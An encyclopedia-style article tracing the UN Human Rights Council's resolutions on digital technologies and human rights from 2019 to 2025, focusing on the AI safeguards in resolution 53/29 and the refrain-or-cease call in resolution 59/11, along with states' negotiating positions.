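# UN Human Rights Council resolution 53/29 and later resolutions on digital technologies and artificial intelligence

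## The Human Rights Council and its first digital technology resolutions, 2019 to 2021

The United Nations Human Rights Council has adopted a resolution titled "New and emerging digital technologies and human rights" every two years since 2019. South Korea leads the drafting, together with Austria, Brazil, Denmark, Morocco and Singapore. The resolutions address how digital technologies can help or harm human rights, and what governments, companies and UN bodies should do about it. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *UN Human Rights Council Adopts ROK-led Resolution* (2025), described the series as the Council's first to address the overall human rights effects of new technologies, including artificial intelligence (AI). That description is generous to the early texts, because the first two resolutions, 41/11 of 2019 and 47/23 of 2021, do not contain the words "artificial intelligence".

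### The Council and the weight of its resolutions

The UN General Assembly created the Human Rights Council in 2006 to replace the Commission on Human Rights. The Assembly elects the Council's 47 member states for three-year terms, and other states attend as observers. The Council meets in Geneva for three regular sessions a year. In July 2026 the Assembly reviewed the Council's status within the UN and left it a subsidiary body. The NGO ISHR regretted the decision in *States miss opportunity to strengthen Human Rights Council at its 20th Anniversary* (2026), partly because a higher status could have given the Council's resolutions more political weight.

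That weight is political in any case. *Peacocks & Procedure*, a guide for new delegates (Last and Lee, 2026), calls resolutions "non-binding political expressions" of states' positions. A Council resolution creates no new legal duty for any state. Binding duties come mainly from the human rights treaties that states have ratified, and the Council often restates those duties. Carrying out a resolution at home is up to each government, as the training site ISHR Academy explains.

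Requests to the UN's own staff have more practical effect because they produce reports and meetings that would not otherwise exist. But this work depends on funding, and at its fifty-fifth session, in early 2024, the Council postponed many such activities because the UN was short of cash.

### From draft to adoption

A resolution has two parts. The preamble consists of unnumbered paragraphs that recall earlier decisions and give reasons. The numbered operative paragraphs contain what the Council calls for or requests, such as a report or an expert meeting. A concern stated in the preamble therefore sets the context, but nobody has to act on it. The choice of verb also matters. Last and Lee describe delegations bargaining over whether the Council "welcomes" a report or merely "notes" it. "Notes" is weaker, so a state that does not support the report would naturally prefer it.

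A state or a core group of states writes the first version of a resolution, known as the zero draft, and one delegation is in charge of drafting. The core group then takes other states through the draft paragraph by paragraph in informal consultations. The Council requires at least one such meeting, and a long or controversial text may need four or more. NGOs can attend, and most core groups let them comment. Between meetings, the core group rewrites the draft and negotiates with individual delegations. It then formally submits ("tables") the text, usually in the second-to-last week of the session.

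States show support for a draft by co-sponsoring it. According to UN Today, those that sign before the tabling deadline appear on the draft's front page, and others can add their names until two weeks after adoption.

Any state can lead or co-sponsor a draft, but only the 47 members vote. Other delegations can propose amendments that the core group opposes, and the members vote on those first. If no member asks for a vote on the resolution itself, the Council adopts it without one, which delegates also call adoption by consensus. If a member does ask, a simple majority decides. Abstentions do not count, and a tie defeats the text. Defeats are very rare, and the Council rejected a draft resolution for the first time in 2021.

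A member that dislikes a text but does not want to force a vote can instead state for the record that it dissociates itself from the consensus or from particular paragraphs. The resolution is still recorded as adopted without a vote, even though members may have disagreed considerably about it.

### Who does the work, and by what standard

The Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR), the part of the UN Secretariat that deals with human rights, does most of the work that the digital technology resolutions request. It writes the reports and organises the meetings that the Council asks for. The Council also appoints independent experts, such as special rapporteurs, to report on one theme or one country. These experts are collectively called the special procedures. The treaty bodies, which are separate from the Council, are committees of experts that each monitor how states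 carry out a particular human rights treaty.

The Council can turn to its Advisory Committee for research. The Council set up this group of 18 experts as a think tank, but Last and Lee write that it has done "a lot more tanking than thinking".

The resolutions' provisions on companies rely on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Council unanimously endorsed in 2011. Under these principles, states have a duty to protect people from abuses by business, companies have a responsibility to respect human rights wherever they operate, and victims should have access to a remedy. The main tool for companies is human rights due diligence. The company looks for harm that it may cause, contribute to or be directly linked to through its business relationships, acts to prevent or reduce that harm, and accounts publicly for what it has done. Due diligence includes consulting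 people its products may affect.

### Resolution 41/11 and the Advisory Committee's report

The UN Human Rights Council adopted resolution 41/11, *New and emerging digital technologies and human rights*, without a vote on 11 July 2019. The two-page text is mostly a request for information. Its preamble focuses on what technology could do for people with disabilities, for gender equality and for development, and the resolution does not list rights at risk. The closest it comes to mentioning AI is a remark on rapid technological change, including change "at an exponential pace", whose effects the Council described as "not fully understood". It addresses companies mainly through a one-line reference to the Guiding Principles.

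In the operative paragraphs, the Council asked the Advisory Committee for a report on the "possible impacts, opportunities and challenges" of new digital technologies for human rights. The report was to map existing UN initiatives and recommend how the Council and its experts could address any gaps. The Committee had two years to prepare it, with no extra money. The Council also scheduled a panel discussion for 2020, where the Committee was to give a progress update.

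The Council was already addressing AI by name, but in its separate series of resolutions on the right to privacy. In September 2019, two months after resolution 41/11, it requested an expert seminar on AI in resolution 42/15. That request led to a report by OHCHR (2021) on AI and privacy.

The UN Human Rights Council Advisory Committee's *Report of the Advisory Committee on its twenty-fifth session* (2021) records that Changrok Soh led the drafting of the Committee's study until Soh's term ended in September 2020, and that Buhm-Suk Baek of South Korea took over as rapporteur. The drafting group's eleven members included experts from China, Russia, India and Brazil. The pandemic delayed the Committee's session from August 2020 to February 2021, when the Committee discussed a draft. The NGO ECNL's *Briefer on the UN Study* (2021), published that same week, praised parts of the draft but objected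 that it gave too little attention to inclusive dialogue and civil society participation.

In May 2021, the UN Human Rights Council Advisory Committee issued its 19-page final report, *Possible impacts, opportunities and challenges of new and emerging digital technologies* (2021). The Committee's chair, Ajai Malhotra, presented its main finding to the Council that September. According to the Geneva Centre's *Interactive dialogue with the Human Rights Council Advisory Committee* (2021), the Committee found gaps in the existing human rights framework and proposed to close them with an approach based on three pillars: a holistic understanding of technology, a holistic approach to human rights, and holistic governance. The problems it examined included mass surveillance, poor cybersecurity, the excessive turning of life into data, hate speech, false information and overreaching regulation of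 the internet. This broad approach does not single out any one technology, which may help explain why the next resolution did not single out AI.

### Resolution 47/23 and the vote of 2021

Resolution 47/23, the UN Human Rights Council's *New and emerging digital technologies and human rights* (2021), is about twice as long as its 2019 predecessor and more specific about harm. In the preamble, the Council named rights that digital technologies may endanger, including privacy, non-discrimination, free expression, peaceful assembly and the right to an effective remedy. It criticised internet shutdowns, censorship and unlawful surveillance during the COVID-19 pandemic, and raised the spread of disinformation. Human rights due diligence, absent from the 2019 text, appears in both the preamble and the operative paragraphs.

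The wording that comes closest to addressing AI is a preambular clause on "appropriate safeguards and human oversight in the application of new and emerging digital technologies". People often call for human oversight in debates about automated decisions, but this clause applies it to every kind of digital technology. The Council did not define human oversight or ask anyone to provide it.

The preamble of resolution 47/23 repeats two of the Advisory Committee's three pillars, the holistic understanding of technology and holistic governance, almost word for word. The Council welcomed the Committee's work but only took note of its report. *Guardrails and coordination on AI* (Global Partners Digital, 2023) states that the Committee had called for a systematic review of human rights and new technologies across the UN, and that the 2021 resolution took up this request. However, the resolution's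 operative paragraphs contain no such review, which came only with the next resolution.

The Council requested two expert consultations, one on how the Guiding Principles apply in practice to technology companies and one on human rights in technical standard-setting, with a report from OHCHR on each. It also invited OHCHR to keep helping companies with due diligence and to assist governments that asked for help with laws and policies.

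This time the UN Human Rights Council held a vote, adopting a revised version of the draft on 13 July 2021. Of its 47 members, 44 voted in favour, including Russia, Cuba and India, and the other three, China, Eritrea and Venezuela, abstained. Morocco and Singapore were part of the core group but could not vote because they were not Council members that year. The official record gives no reasons for the abstentions.

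### OHCHR's two reports

OHCHR held the consultation on technology companies in March 2022 and published its report, *The practical application of the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2022), in April. The main finding was that the Guiding Principles were already a suitable standard, but too few governments and companies were using them. Governments had tended to react to digital technologies case by case, sometimes overlooking the principles altogether. A growing number of technology companies had published human rights commitments that referred to the principles, but much of the sector had not engaged with the human rights risks of its activities. OHCHR also urged governments to coordinate so that companies would not face conflicting rules.

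The other report is about technical standards, which are agreed ways of doing something so that different products work together, as with Wi-Fi or the JPEG image format. Engineers write most standards, and compliance is usually voluntary, but their design choices can affect very large numbers of people. OHCHR's *Human rights and technical standard-setting processes for new and emerging digital technologies* (2023) gives the example of HTTP, the protocol for transferring web pages. HTTP has no built-in encryption, which contributed to the rise of mass surveillance programmes. The later spread of an encrypted version, HTTPS, greatly improved privacy and security.

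OHCHR found that standards can either support human rights or enable violations, and that the organisations that write them rarely take human rights into account. The process favours large companies and the governments of rich countries. Civil society participation is extremely limited in many of these organisations, and high costs keep out people from poorer countries. At the Internet Engineering Task Force, the largest forum for internet standards, 38.9 per cent of meeting participants came from the United States, according to data presented in 2021. OHCHR also recorded that some participants object to considering human rights because they regard standards as purely technical, while others fear delay or higher costs. OHCHR said that standard-setting organisations should open up their proceedings and carry out human rights due diligence themselves.

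AI is a small part of this report. OHCHR mentioned work on standards against bias in AI systems, including an Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers standard on algorithmic bias. It also warned that governments sometimes let standard-setting organisations define what a law requires, citing the European Union's AI Act, then still a draft, in a footnote. Decisions that affect people's rights can then pass to bodies that voters do not control. OHCHR insisted that states remain bound by their human rights obligations when they delegate such work.

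In resolution 47/23, the Council encouraged states and businesses to implement the Guiding Principles. OHCHR went further in the 2023 report. It argued that the state's duty to protect human rights includes a duty to pass laws requiring companies to carry out due diligence.

The Council has voted on only one resolution in the series, the 2021 text, which does not mention AI. It adopted resolution 53/29 in July 2023 and resolution 59/11 in July 2025 without a vote.

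| Resolution | Date | Form of adoption | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41/11 | 11 July 2019 | Without a vote | Advisory Committee report on impacts, opportunities and challenges |
| 47/23 | 13 July 2021 | Recorded vote: 44 in favour, 0 against, 3 abstentions | Two OHCHR reports, on technology companies and on technical standard-setting |
| 53/29 | 14 July 2023 | Without a vote | OHCHR report mapping UN human rights work on digital technologies |
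| 59/11 | 7 July 2025 | Without a vote | OHCHR study of state obligations and company responsibilities |

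## Resolution 53/29 of July 2023

The UN Human Rights Council adopted resolution 53/29 on 14 July 2023. It was the first resolution in the series to mention AI, and much of its new material is about AI. The subject appears in two preamble paragraphs, one long operative paragraph on safeguards, and three requests to OHCHR.

The broadcaster eNCA's news report on the adoption, *UN rights council calls for AI transparency*, linked the resolution to the scramble to regulate chatbots after ChatGPT launched in late 2022. The Council had already addressed AI in its privacy resolutions, although the report described resolution 53/29 as the Council's "first look at the development of AI".

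### Benefits and risks in the preamble

In the preamble, the UN Human Rights Council recognised that AI systems can support human rights "when adequate human rights safeguards are in place". This condition applies to all the benefits the Council listed, which were better access to information, public life, health care and education; progress on gender equality; support for older people and people with disabilities; and action on climate change.

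The Council said that AI systems "can entail serious risks" when used without appropriate safeguards. It named seven uses: identification, tracking, profiling, facial recognition, "the generation of synthetic photorealistic images", behavioural prediction and the scoring of individuals. The rights at risk include privacy, free expression, freedom of thought and religion, equal protection of the law, and a fair and public hearing. The Council added that AI can embed and worsen bias, which may lead to discrimination, and can intensify misinformation, disinformation and hate speech, which may lead to violence.

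The resolution's only reference to generative AI is the phrase about synthetic images, meaning computer-made pictures that look like photographs. It does not mention chatbots, machine-written text or cloned voices. The resolution's safeguards cover "artificial intelligence systems" in general, including chatbots, but none deals with problems specific to generative AI.

The paragraph ends with the resolution's strongest statement on AI, that "certain applications of artificial intelligence present an unacceptable risk to human rights". The Council did not identify any of these applications. Global Partners Digital wrote that the text cites behavioural prediction and the scoring of individuals as examples, but the adopted text lists both earlier, among uses that carry "serious risks" without appropriate safeguards. Safeguards might make a serious risk tolerable, while "unacceptable" suggests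 that a government should not allow the application at all. Each government can still decide for itself whether facial recognition, for example, is unacceptable. The statement appears only in the preamble.

### The safeguards in operative paragraph 3

Operative paragraph 3 contains nearly everything the UN Human Rights Council said in the resolution about making AI safe for human rights. In it, the Council "highlights the importance of the need to respect, protect and promote human rights" throughout the life cycle of AI systems and lists six matters that need "particular attention". "Highlights" is a weak verb, and the paragraph does not call upon anyone to act.

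The Council used stronger wording in another resolution it adopted that morning, on violence against women and girls in detention. According to UN Geneva's press summary of the meeting, *Human Rights Council Adopts Five Resolutions* (2023), the Council "calls upon States to take immediate and effective action" in that resolution. The summary's account of resolution 53/29 covers only the requests to OHCHR and does not mention AI.

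The opening of paragraph 3 does not name an addressee either. Most of the six clauses describe a task without assigning it to governments, companies or anyone else.

Clause (a) concerns protecting individuals from harm caused by AI systems, including by ensuring that the systems are safe, introducing frameworks for human rights impact assessments (studies of how a system may affect people's rights), and exercising due diligence. It also covers effective remedies, human oversight, accountability and legal responsibility. The Council moved human oversight from the preamble, where it was in 2021, to the operative part and applied it to AI, but still did not define it.

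**Discrimination and training data.** Clause (b), the longest and most concrete, covers discrimination based on race, gender, age, disability, nationality, religion, language and other grounds, at every stage from a system's conception to its "further deployment". The Council asked for attention to people at greater risk, including minorities, Indigenous Peoples, people in rural areas and economically disadvantaged people. It also said that training data should be "accurate, relevant and representative" and "audited against encoded bias". A system trained on past hiring decisions, for instance, can reproduce the prejudices behind them, and auditing the data is one way to find this early. The Council did not say who should carry out the audit or what should happen if it finds bias.

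Clause (c) covers promoting the transparency of AI systems and the "adequate explainability" of decisions made with their help. A system's output is explainable if someone can give understandable reasons for it. The Council tied both aims to the level of risk, so a system that helps decide asylum claims would presumably need more explanation than one that recommends films. It did not define the risk levels or say who should receive the explanation.

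Clause (d) covers how people collect, use, share, archive and delete data for AI systems. It is the only clause that refers to both governments and companies. Governments should act consistently with their "respective obligations" under human rights law, and companies with their responsibilities under the Guiding Principles. Since both standards already existed, the clause mainly confirms that they apply to AI data.

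Clause (e), which addresses governments most directly, concerns strengthening their capacity to oversee AI and the sectors that use it, and to enforce the rules. The Council added "as necessary", which lets a government conclude that its existing regulators are sufficient.

Clause (f) promotes research and the sharing of good practice on transparency, human oversight and accountability, in ways that prevent the spread of disinformation and hate speech. This includes the use of AI in content moderation, where platforms decide which posts to remove or restrict. The Council balanced this aim with a requirement to protect freedom of expression, since a system that removes hate speech can also remove lawful speech. Because the clause promotes research, it does not commit governments to regulating platforms.

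The paragraph reads more like an agreed list of topics for governments and companies to work on than a set of instructions, but news coverage made it sound firmer. eNCA reported that the Council "called for" transparency and explainability, and The Wire's *From China to AI, How India Voted* (2023) described the paragraph as giving "a number of directions".

### The requests to OHCHR

The verb changes to "requests" in paragraphs 5 to 7, where the UN Human Rights Council gave OHCHR three tasks. Each mentions AI explicitly.

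| Paragraph | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Map UN human rights work on digital technologies, identify gaps and recommend how to address them, in consultation with states | Fifty-sixth session, June and July 2024 |
| 6 | Expand OHCHR's capacity in this field, and advise states that ask for help as well as relevant UN organisations | None |
| 7 | Hold an expert consultation on how the Guiding Principles apply to technology companies, and report on it | Fifty-ninth session, June and July 2025 |

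Paragraph 5 called for the review of UN work that the 2021 resolution had left out, and led to OHCHR's mapping report. It guarantees only states a part in preparing that report, whereas the work under paragraph 7 also includes companies, civil society and academics. Global Partners Digital asked OHCHR to consult more widely on the mapping report too. It also warned that OHCHR's larger role could duplicate other UN projects in "an already overcrowded field".

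Two other operative paragraphs, on regulation and on the Council's own work, are weaker. In paragraph 2 the Council "notes" the UN Secretary-General's call for governments to put human rights at the centre of laws on digital technology. In paragraph 8 the Council encourages discussions about how it could work more effectively on the subject.

### Late changes to the draft

NGOs had sought a much stronger text. On 19 June, the opening day of the session, *UN* (2023), by the free expression organisation ARTICLE 19, called for "red lines" and bans on technologies that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law. Its example was emotion recognition, software that claims to infer people's feelings from their faces or behaviour. It argued that the Council should act before such technologies became widespread. Global Partners Digital also pressed for a recommendation to halt or ban AI systems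 incompatible with human rights law, and sent informal written comments during the negotiations.

Negotiators had almost settled the wording on AI by 12 July. The revised draft of that date, L.27/Rev.1, is available in French as the UN Human Rights Council's *Nouvelles technologies numériques et droits de l'homme* (2023). It contains the statement on unacceptable risk and the six clauses of paragraph 3 in nearly their final form, and it has no ban. The French draft differs slightly from the adopted English text, making AI's benefits depend on "solides garanties" (robust safeguards) rather than "adequate" ones. Negotiators may have weakened the wording later, or the difference may come from the translation.

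The clearer change is in paragraph 6. Under the revised draft, OHCHR would have assisted governments through means including its field presences, and advised all relevant UN organisations, mechanisms, bodies and processes. The adopted version replaces the reference to field presences with "at the regional level" and mentions only organisations and bodies. UN Geneva records that the Council adopted the draft "as orally revised", meaning with changes announced at the meeting, which would explain the narrower wording. India had asked for a more gradual expansion of OHCHR's work and later complained that the core group had not "fully accommodated" this request, so the narrower wording may have been a partial concession to India.

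Some NGO summaries describe provisions that the adopted resolution does not contain. ECNL's *UN HRC resolutions offer crucial safeguards for civil society* (2023) gives the wider version of paragraph 6, which lists mechanisms and processes among the recipients of OHCHR's advice. ECNL also cites the resolution by a form of the draft's number, so it probably worked from the draft. Global Partners Digital wrote that OHCHR would develop "a publicly accessible digital resource", but the Council did not request one. It also said the text links AI systems to gender-based violence, but the relevant paragraph of the preamble is about violence that occurs through, or is amplified by, "the use of technology" in general.

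China proposed its own changes on 13 July, the day before the adoption. Its written amendment, the UN Human Rights Council's *对决议草案 A/HRC/53/L.27/Rev.1 的修正* (2023), would have changed the preamble by replacing a "human rights-based approach" to digital technologies with a people-centred approach, and a "human rights perspective" in technical standard-setting with a people-centred perspective. The original phrases refer to legal obligations that people can hold a government to. "People-centred" has no fixed legal meaning, and a government could use it to describe almost any policy meant to benefit the public. Neither phrase is specifically about AI, so the amendment would not have changed the AI safeguards.

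The Council kept the original wording. UN Geneva lists no vote on China's amendment, although it records votes on three amendments to another draft that morning. Universal Rights Group's *Report on the 53rd session of the Human Rights Council* (2023) counted 17 written amendments during the session, eight rejected by vote and nine withdrawn by their sponsors. China therefore almost certainly withdrew its amendment.

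### Adoption without a vote

The front page of the revised draft lists 42 sponsors, most of them European, but only 13 were members of the UN Human Rights Council. Morocco was the only member of the core group that could have voted. No Council member asked for a vote, and the Council adopted the resolution by consensus.

South Korea's ambassador, Yun Seong-deok, stressed the protection of human rights throughout the life cycle of AI systems, according to eNCA. The US ambassador, Michele Taylor, called the resolution a step forward for the Council and praised it for recognising both the harms and the benefits of AI. The United States supported the text in the meeting, but neither it nor the United Kingdom was among the 42 sponsors of the revised draft. The UK ambassador, Simon Manley, expressed deep concern about the use of technology to restrict free expression, association and peaceful assembly.

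China dissociated itself from the whole resolution, as The Wire reported. Its representative told the Council that the text had some "controversial content". The amendment suggests that China objected at least partly to human rights as the framework for governing technology.

The Indian diplomat Seema Pujani told the Council that India would "join consensus" and dissociate itself only from paragraph 3, according to the Permanent Mission of India, Geneva's *General Comments by India on consideration of the Resolution* (2023). She said this was because the paragraph "employs non-consensual language", but did not identify the words in question. eNCA instead reported that India, like China, had dissociated itself from the consensus.

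India also found the text unbalanced because the Council referred repeatedly to the Guiding Principles without acknowledging the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights. It wanted the Council to recognize the work on AI standards at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency that India considered well placed to lead on the subject. The Council had noted UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence but not the ITU's work. India feared, too, that a large expansion of OHCHR's technology work under paragraph 6 "may curtail its functions", given how many other subjects the office covers.

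India did not object to governing AI as such. Pujani pointed to India's 2018 national AI strategy, its 2021 principles for responsible AI, and a standard the government had released earlier that month for assessing the fairness of AI systems.

The Council adopted the resolution without a vote, so ECNL understandably wrote that the Council had adopted it "unanimously", but support had fallen since 2021. India, which had voted for the earlier resolution, accepted most of the new text but rejected the paragraph containing the AI safeguards. China went from abstaining to dissociating itself from the entire resolution.

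### Consensus or a ban

Global Partners Digital called the statement on unacceptable risk a "weakened version" of what NGOs had sought. It regretted that the Council had not recommended halting or banning AI systems that are incompatible with human rights law, as OHCHR had in its 2021 report on privacy. It also wanted a clearer statement that safeguards must be in place before anyone releases or uses a system. The Council's reference to the whole life cycle implies early action, but does not make a system's release conditional on it. Global Partners Digital also objected that the Council had not mentioned migrants, refugees or stateless people, who are often subject to AI systems at borders. Paragraph 3 partly covers this gap by including nationality among the grounds of discrimination.

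ARTICLE 19 was more positive about the same statement. In an article after the session, also titled *UN* (2023), it welcomed the words "unacceptable risk" as consistent with its advocacy, and urged governments and companies to act on them by banning technologies that cannot comply with human rights law. Using the statement as a basis for future bans is reasonable as a campaign strategy. But the Council did not conclude that these technologies should be banned, and a government that continues to use emotion recognition is not contradicting the resolution.

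The case for the compromise is that a non-binding resolution depends heavily on how many governments accept it. Global Partners Digital itself judged the changes positive overall, partly because they showed "baseline areas of consensus" among states. The Council divided on other resolutions that same morning, adopting one on companies active in Israeli settlements by 31 votes to 3, with 13 abstentions, and one on development by 30 votes to 12, with 5 abstentions. A ban could have led China to request a vote instead of only dissociating itself, and could have given other governments a reason to oppose the text. Because there was no vote, no government is on record as voting against the AI safeguards, and diplomats can later reuse the wording as language the Council has already agreed.

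The core group could probably have passed a somewhat stronger text by a vote, even if several members had opposed it, since no member had voted against the 2021 resolution. Stronger wording may also have been compatible with consensus. Within a year, the General Assembly had unanimously called on states to "refrain from or cease" using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law, according to Derechos Digitales' *Joint Civil Society Statement UN General Assembly Resolution on AI*.

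## The follow-up reports and resolution 59/11 of July 2025

Resolution 53/29 led to two OHCHR reports, one in 2024 surveying UN human rights work on digital technologies and one in 2025 on technology companies. In July 2025 the Council adopted the next resolution in the series, 59/11, which contains much less detail on AI. The core group removed the six-part list of safeguards and both preamble paragraphs about AI. It also added the series' first call for governments to stop using certain AI applications.

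### The mapping report

Scott Campbell, a senior human rights officer at OHCHR, presented the mapping report to the Council in early July 2024, according to the Geneva Centre's *Presentation of OHCHR's Mapping Report on Human Rights* (2024). WFUNA's *WIMUN New York 2026 Study Guide* (2025), written for a student conference, reprints the report. OHCHR reviewed work by the Council, the treaty bodies, the special procedures and its own staff, and sorted it by themes such as internet shutdowns, hate speech, surveillance and children's rights. It did not attempt a complete inventory because the volume of work had reached "an astounding level". The special procedures alone had discussed digital technology in at least 135 reports.

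Many UN human rights bodies had worked on AI, but their coverage was uneven. Special rapporteurs had examined its effects on free expression, privacy, freedom of thought, education, health, older people and people with disabilities. The treaty bodies had concentrated on racial and gender discrimination, often in policing and surveillance. In 2020, OHCHR had studied the use of facial recognition at protests. In 2023, it began drafting guidance on how the Guiding Principles apply to generative AI, a subject that resolution 53/29 barely addresses.

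The many reports did not always provide usable guidance. On social media, OHCHR found that the treaty bodies and the universal periodic review, in which states examine one another's human rights records, had often raised problems without giving governments detailed advice on how to regulate platforms. The special rapporteur on freedom of expression, however, had set out a full framework for content moderation in 2018.

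Problems in the UN's own organisation shaped the next resolution. When South Korea's ambassador, Yun Seong-deok, introduced it in 2025, he listed "lack of coordination and coherence, overlaps and contradictions and insufficient implementation", according to the UN Human Rights Council's *Summary record of the 31st meeting* (2025). A survey of reports cannot show whether they led any government to change its practice, which helps explain why the core group wanted a further study.

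### OHCHR's report on technology companies

OHCHR presented its report on technology companies at the fifty-ninth session, in June and July 2025, as the Council had requested in resolution 53/29. The report concentrated on AI, whereas OHCHR's 2022 report on the same subject had covered the sector in general. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre, in *United Nations*, explains that OHCHR looked at how the Guiding Principles can be applied by governments and by the companies that design, develop and implement AI. OHCHR also discussed how quickly AI is changing work. The core group welcomed the mapping report in the preamble of resolution 59/11 but did not mention the 2025 report.

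*Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025), by the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, was submitted to the same session as OHCHR's report and also applies the Guiding Principles to AI, so the two are easy to confuse. The Working Group is made up of independent experts, and its report has a narrower subject, the purchase and use of AI systems. The Council had not asked for it in resolution 53/29.

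### Proposals for a task force and a dedicated expert

While OHCHR was surveying existing work, the Council's President was looking for better ways to organise it, and in February 2024 appointed co-facilitators to lead discussions on AI and the digital divide with governments, experts and civil society. The UN Human Rights Council's *New Technologies, Data, Artificial Intelligence (A.I.), and the Digital Divide* (2024) sets out the eight draft recommendations they prepared for an informal meeting on 9 July 2024.

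The co-facilitators' most ambitious recommendation was a task force with members from different regions and from outside government. It would have brought the Council's separate initiatives into one framework and monitored how AI and its governance were developing. The co-facilitators also suggested exploring a new special procedure, an independent expert on AI, data and the digital divide. Other recommendations needed no new body. For example, states could report on their AI measures during the universal periodic review, and existing experts could cover AI in their reports.

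In resolution 59/11, the Council asked OHCHR to hold regular online meetings between UN bodies and one larger meeting with outside participants, instead of creating the task force or the expert post. The meetings are also meant to improve coordination, but without a permanent institution. Cost may have been one reason for this choice. On the morning it adopted resolution 59/11, the Council extended another expert's mandate for three years at a cost of $2,155,800, about twenty times the resolution's budget. A new expert would also have entered a field that many existing experts already covered.

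### How the text changed

The draft of resolution 59/11, L.14, is available in Arabic as the UN Human Rights Council's *التكنولوجيات الرقمية الجديدة والناشئة وحقوق الإنسان* (2025). The summary record shows no oral changes at the adoption, so the draft should match the final resolution in substance.

| Subject | Resolution 53/29 (2023) | Resolution 59/11 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits of AI | Preamble paragraph that makes them depend on adequate safeguards | Only the benefits of digital technologies in general |
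| Risks of AI | Preamble paragraph on seven uses and on "unacceptable risk" | Only the risks of digital technologies in general |
| Protection from harm, clause (a) | Safety, impact assessments, due diligence, remedies and human oversight for AI | Call to prevent harm from digital technologies, including AI; due diligence and impact assessments by companies |
| Discrimination, clause (b) | Protection at every stage of an AI system, with audits of training data | Grounds of discrimination listed in a preamble paragraph on disinformation; nothing on training data |
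| Transparency, clause (c) | Transparency of AI systems and explainability of decisions | General preamble call for transparency and accountability; nothing on explainability |
| Data, clause (d) | Collection, use, sharing, archiving and deletion of data for AI | Preamble reference to responsible data governance |
| Government oversight, clause (e) | Stronger capacity to oversee AI and enforce rules, "as necessary" | Cooperation between states on skills, research and technology |
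| Research, clause (f) | Good practice on AI, including content moderation | No equivalent |
| Ending the use of AI applications | No equivalent | Refrain-or-cease wording in paragraph 4 |

Some of the deleted material survives in a more general form. For example, the 2023 clause on discrimination concerned AI systems that treat people unfairly. In 2025 the Council listed the same grounds of discrimination, but in connection with false information and hatred spread through digital technologies. A hiring system that rejects women because of its training data falls much more clearly under the 2023 clause.

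Resolution 59/11 mentions human oversight only in the preamble, whereas the 2023 resolution also included it in the list of AI safeguards. The preamble wording is broader than in 2023, covering the whole life cycle of digital technologies and not only their application. The Council again did not define human oversight.

The new references to AI mostly concern international governance. The Council welcomed the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital cooperation, and recognised a UN role in governing AI. It also said that international human rights law should guide two bodies planned under the compact, a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance. It left out the 2023 resolution's reference to UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence.

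The operative part mentions AI only in paragraphs 4 and 5. In paragraph 5, the Council encouraged states to cooperate on centres for building AI skills. None of the three requests to OHCHR mentions AI, whereas all three did in 2023.

Later resolutions in the series were therefore not always more explicit about AI than earlier ones. The Council's list of safeguards for AI is still the one in resolution 53/29. The Council recalled that resolution in 2025 without withdrawing any of it, so the list remains agreed language.

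### The call to refrain or cease

Paragraph 4 is firmer than anything on AI in the 2023 text. In it, the UN Human Rights Council called on states and, where appropriate, other stakeholders to prevent harm to individuals from digital technologies, including AI systems. It also called on them not to use, or to stop using, AI applications that cannot operate in compliance with international human rights law or that pose undue risks to human rights. Czechia told the Council that this wording came from UN General Assembly resolution 78/213.

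In 2023 the Council had only "highlighted" safeguards, whereas paragraph 4 is a direct appeal that names governments first. NGOs had failed to get such a recommendation into resolution 53/29. Two years later they partly succeeded, though the Council still did not name emotion recognition or any other application.

The call applies "unless and until" adequate safeguards are in place, so a police force could stop using an unreliable facial recognition system and resume once it had introduced effective checks. This exception matters mainly for applications that pose undue risks, because no safeguard would be adequate for an application that can never comply with human rights law. The Council did not say how large a risk must be to count as undue, or who should judge whether safeguards are adequate. A government can therefore accept the paragraph and conclude that none of its own systems is affected.

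### Adoption and the positions of states

The draft lists 40 sponsors, including all six members of the core group and the United Kingdom, which had not been among the initial sponsors in 2023. Fourteen of them were Council members. Another 21 states had joined by the time the Council adopted the text. Yun said that the core group wanted to "break down silos" and asked the Council to adopt the text by consensus, as it had done with "previous resolutions on the same subject". This was not quite accurate, since the Council had voted on the 2021 resolution.

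The budget was $107,200. Germany praised the core group for keeping the cost as low as possible and welcomed the emphasis on coordination. The Council also dealt with the UN's financial crisis at that session, according to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Council Concludes Fifty-Ninth Regular Session* (2025). Several speakers presented the resolution as a way to avoid duplicating work.

Brazil had the broader aim of getting states to discuss the regulation of new technologies within the UN. It warned that unregulated use could endanger elections and help extremist and xenophobic movements. Japan spoke of balancing innovation with human rights, while Chile welcomed the wording on gender-based violence and on the responsibilities of companies.

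Czechia gave the most attention to AI. It welcomed the refrain-or-cease wording and suggested that OHCHR could coordinate between the Council and the UN's technical organisations. It also welcomed the reference to a human rights-based approach, "at least in the preamble", which suggests that it would have preferred the reference to appear in the operative part as well.

China joined the consensus on resolution 59/11, having dissociated itself from the whole of resolution 53/29. Its representative, Song Changqing, still objected that the paragraph on the multi-stakeholder meeting did not clearly reflect the Council's rules on NGO participation. He also argued that the resolution should not include language on which states had not agreed, but did not identify that language. The preamble still contained the phrases on a human rights-based approach and a human rights perspective in standard-setting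 that China had tried to replace in 2023.

China could have stayed out of the consensus, as it had earlier that morning on a resolution about civil society. Song attributed the decision to join to the importance of the subject and thanked the core group for its broad consultations. The removal of the AI list may have helped persuade China, although the new call in paragraph 4 was stronger than the wording it replaced.

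India was no longer a Council member, as a recorded vote of all 47 members on another draft that morning shows, and it did not speak. Its silence is therefore poor evidence that the core group had answered its criticisms. The paragraph from which India had dissociated itself was gone, but the core group still did not mention the Working Group on Business and Human Rights or the International Telecommunication Union, both of which India had wanted the Council to acknowledge. The record contains no dissociation from resolution 59/11. The consensus was stronger than in 2023, partly because the membership had changed.

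### The analytical study of 2026

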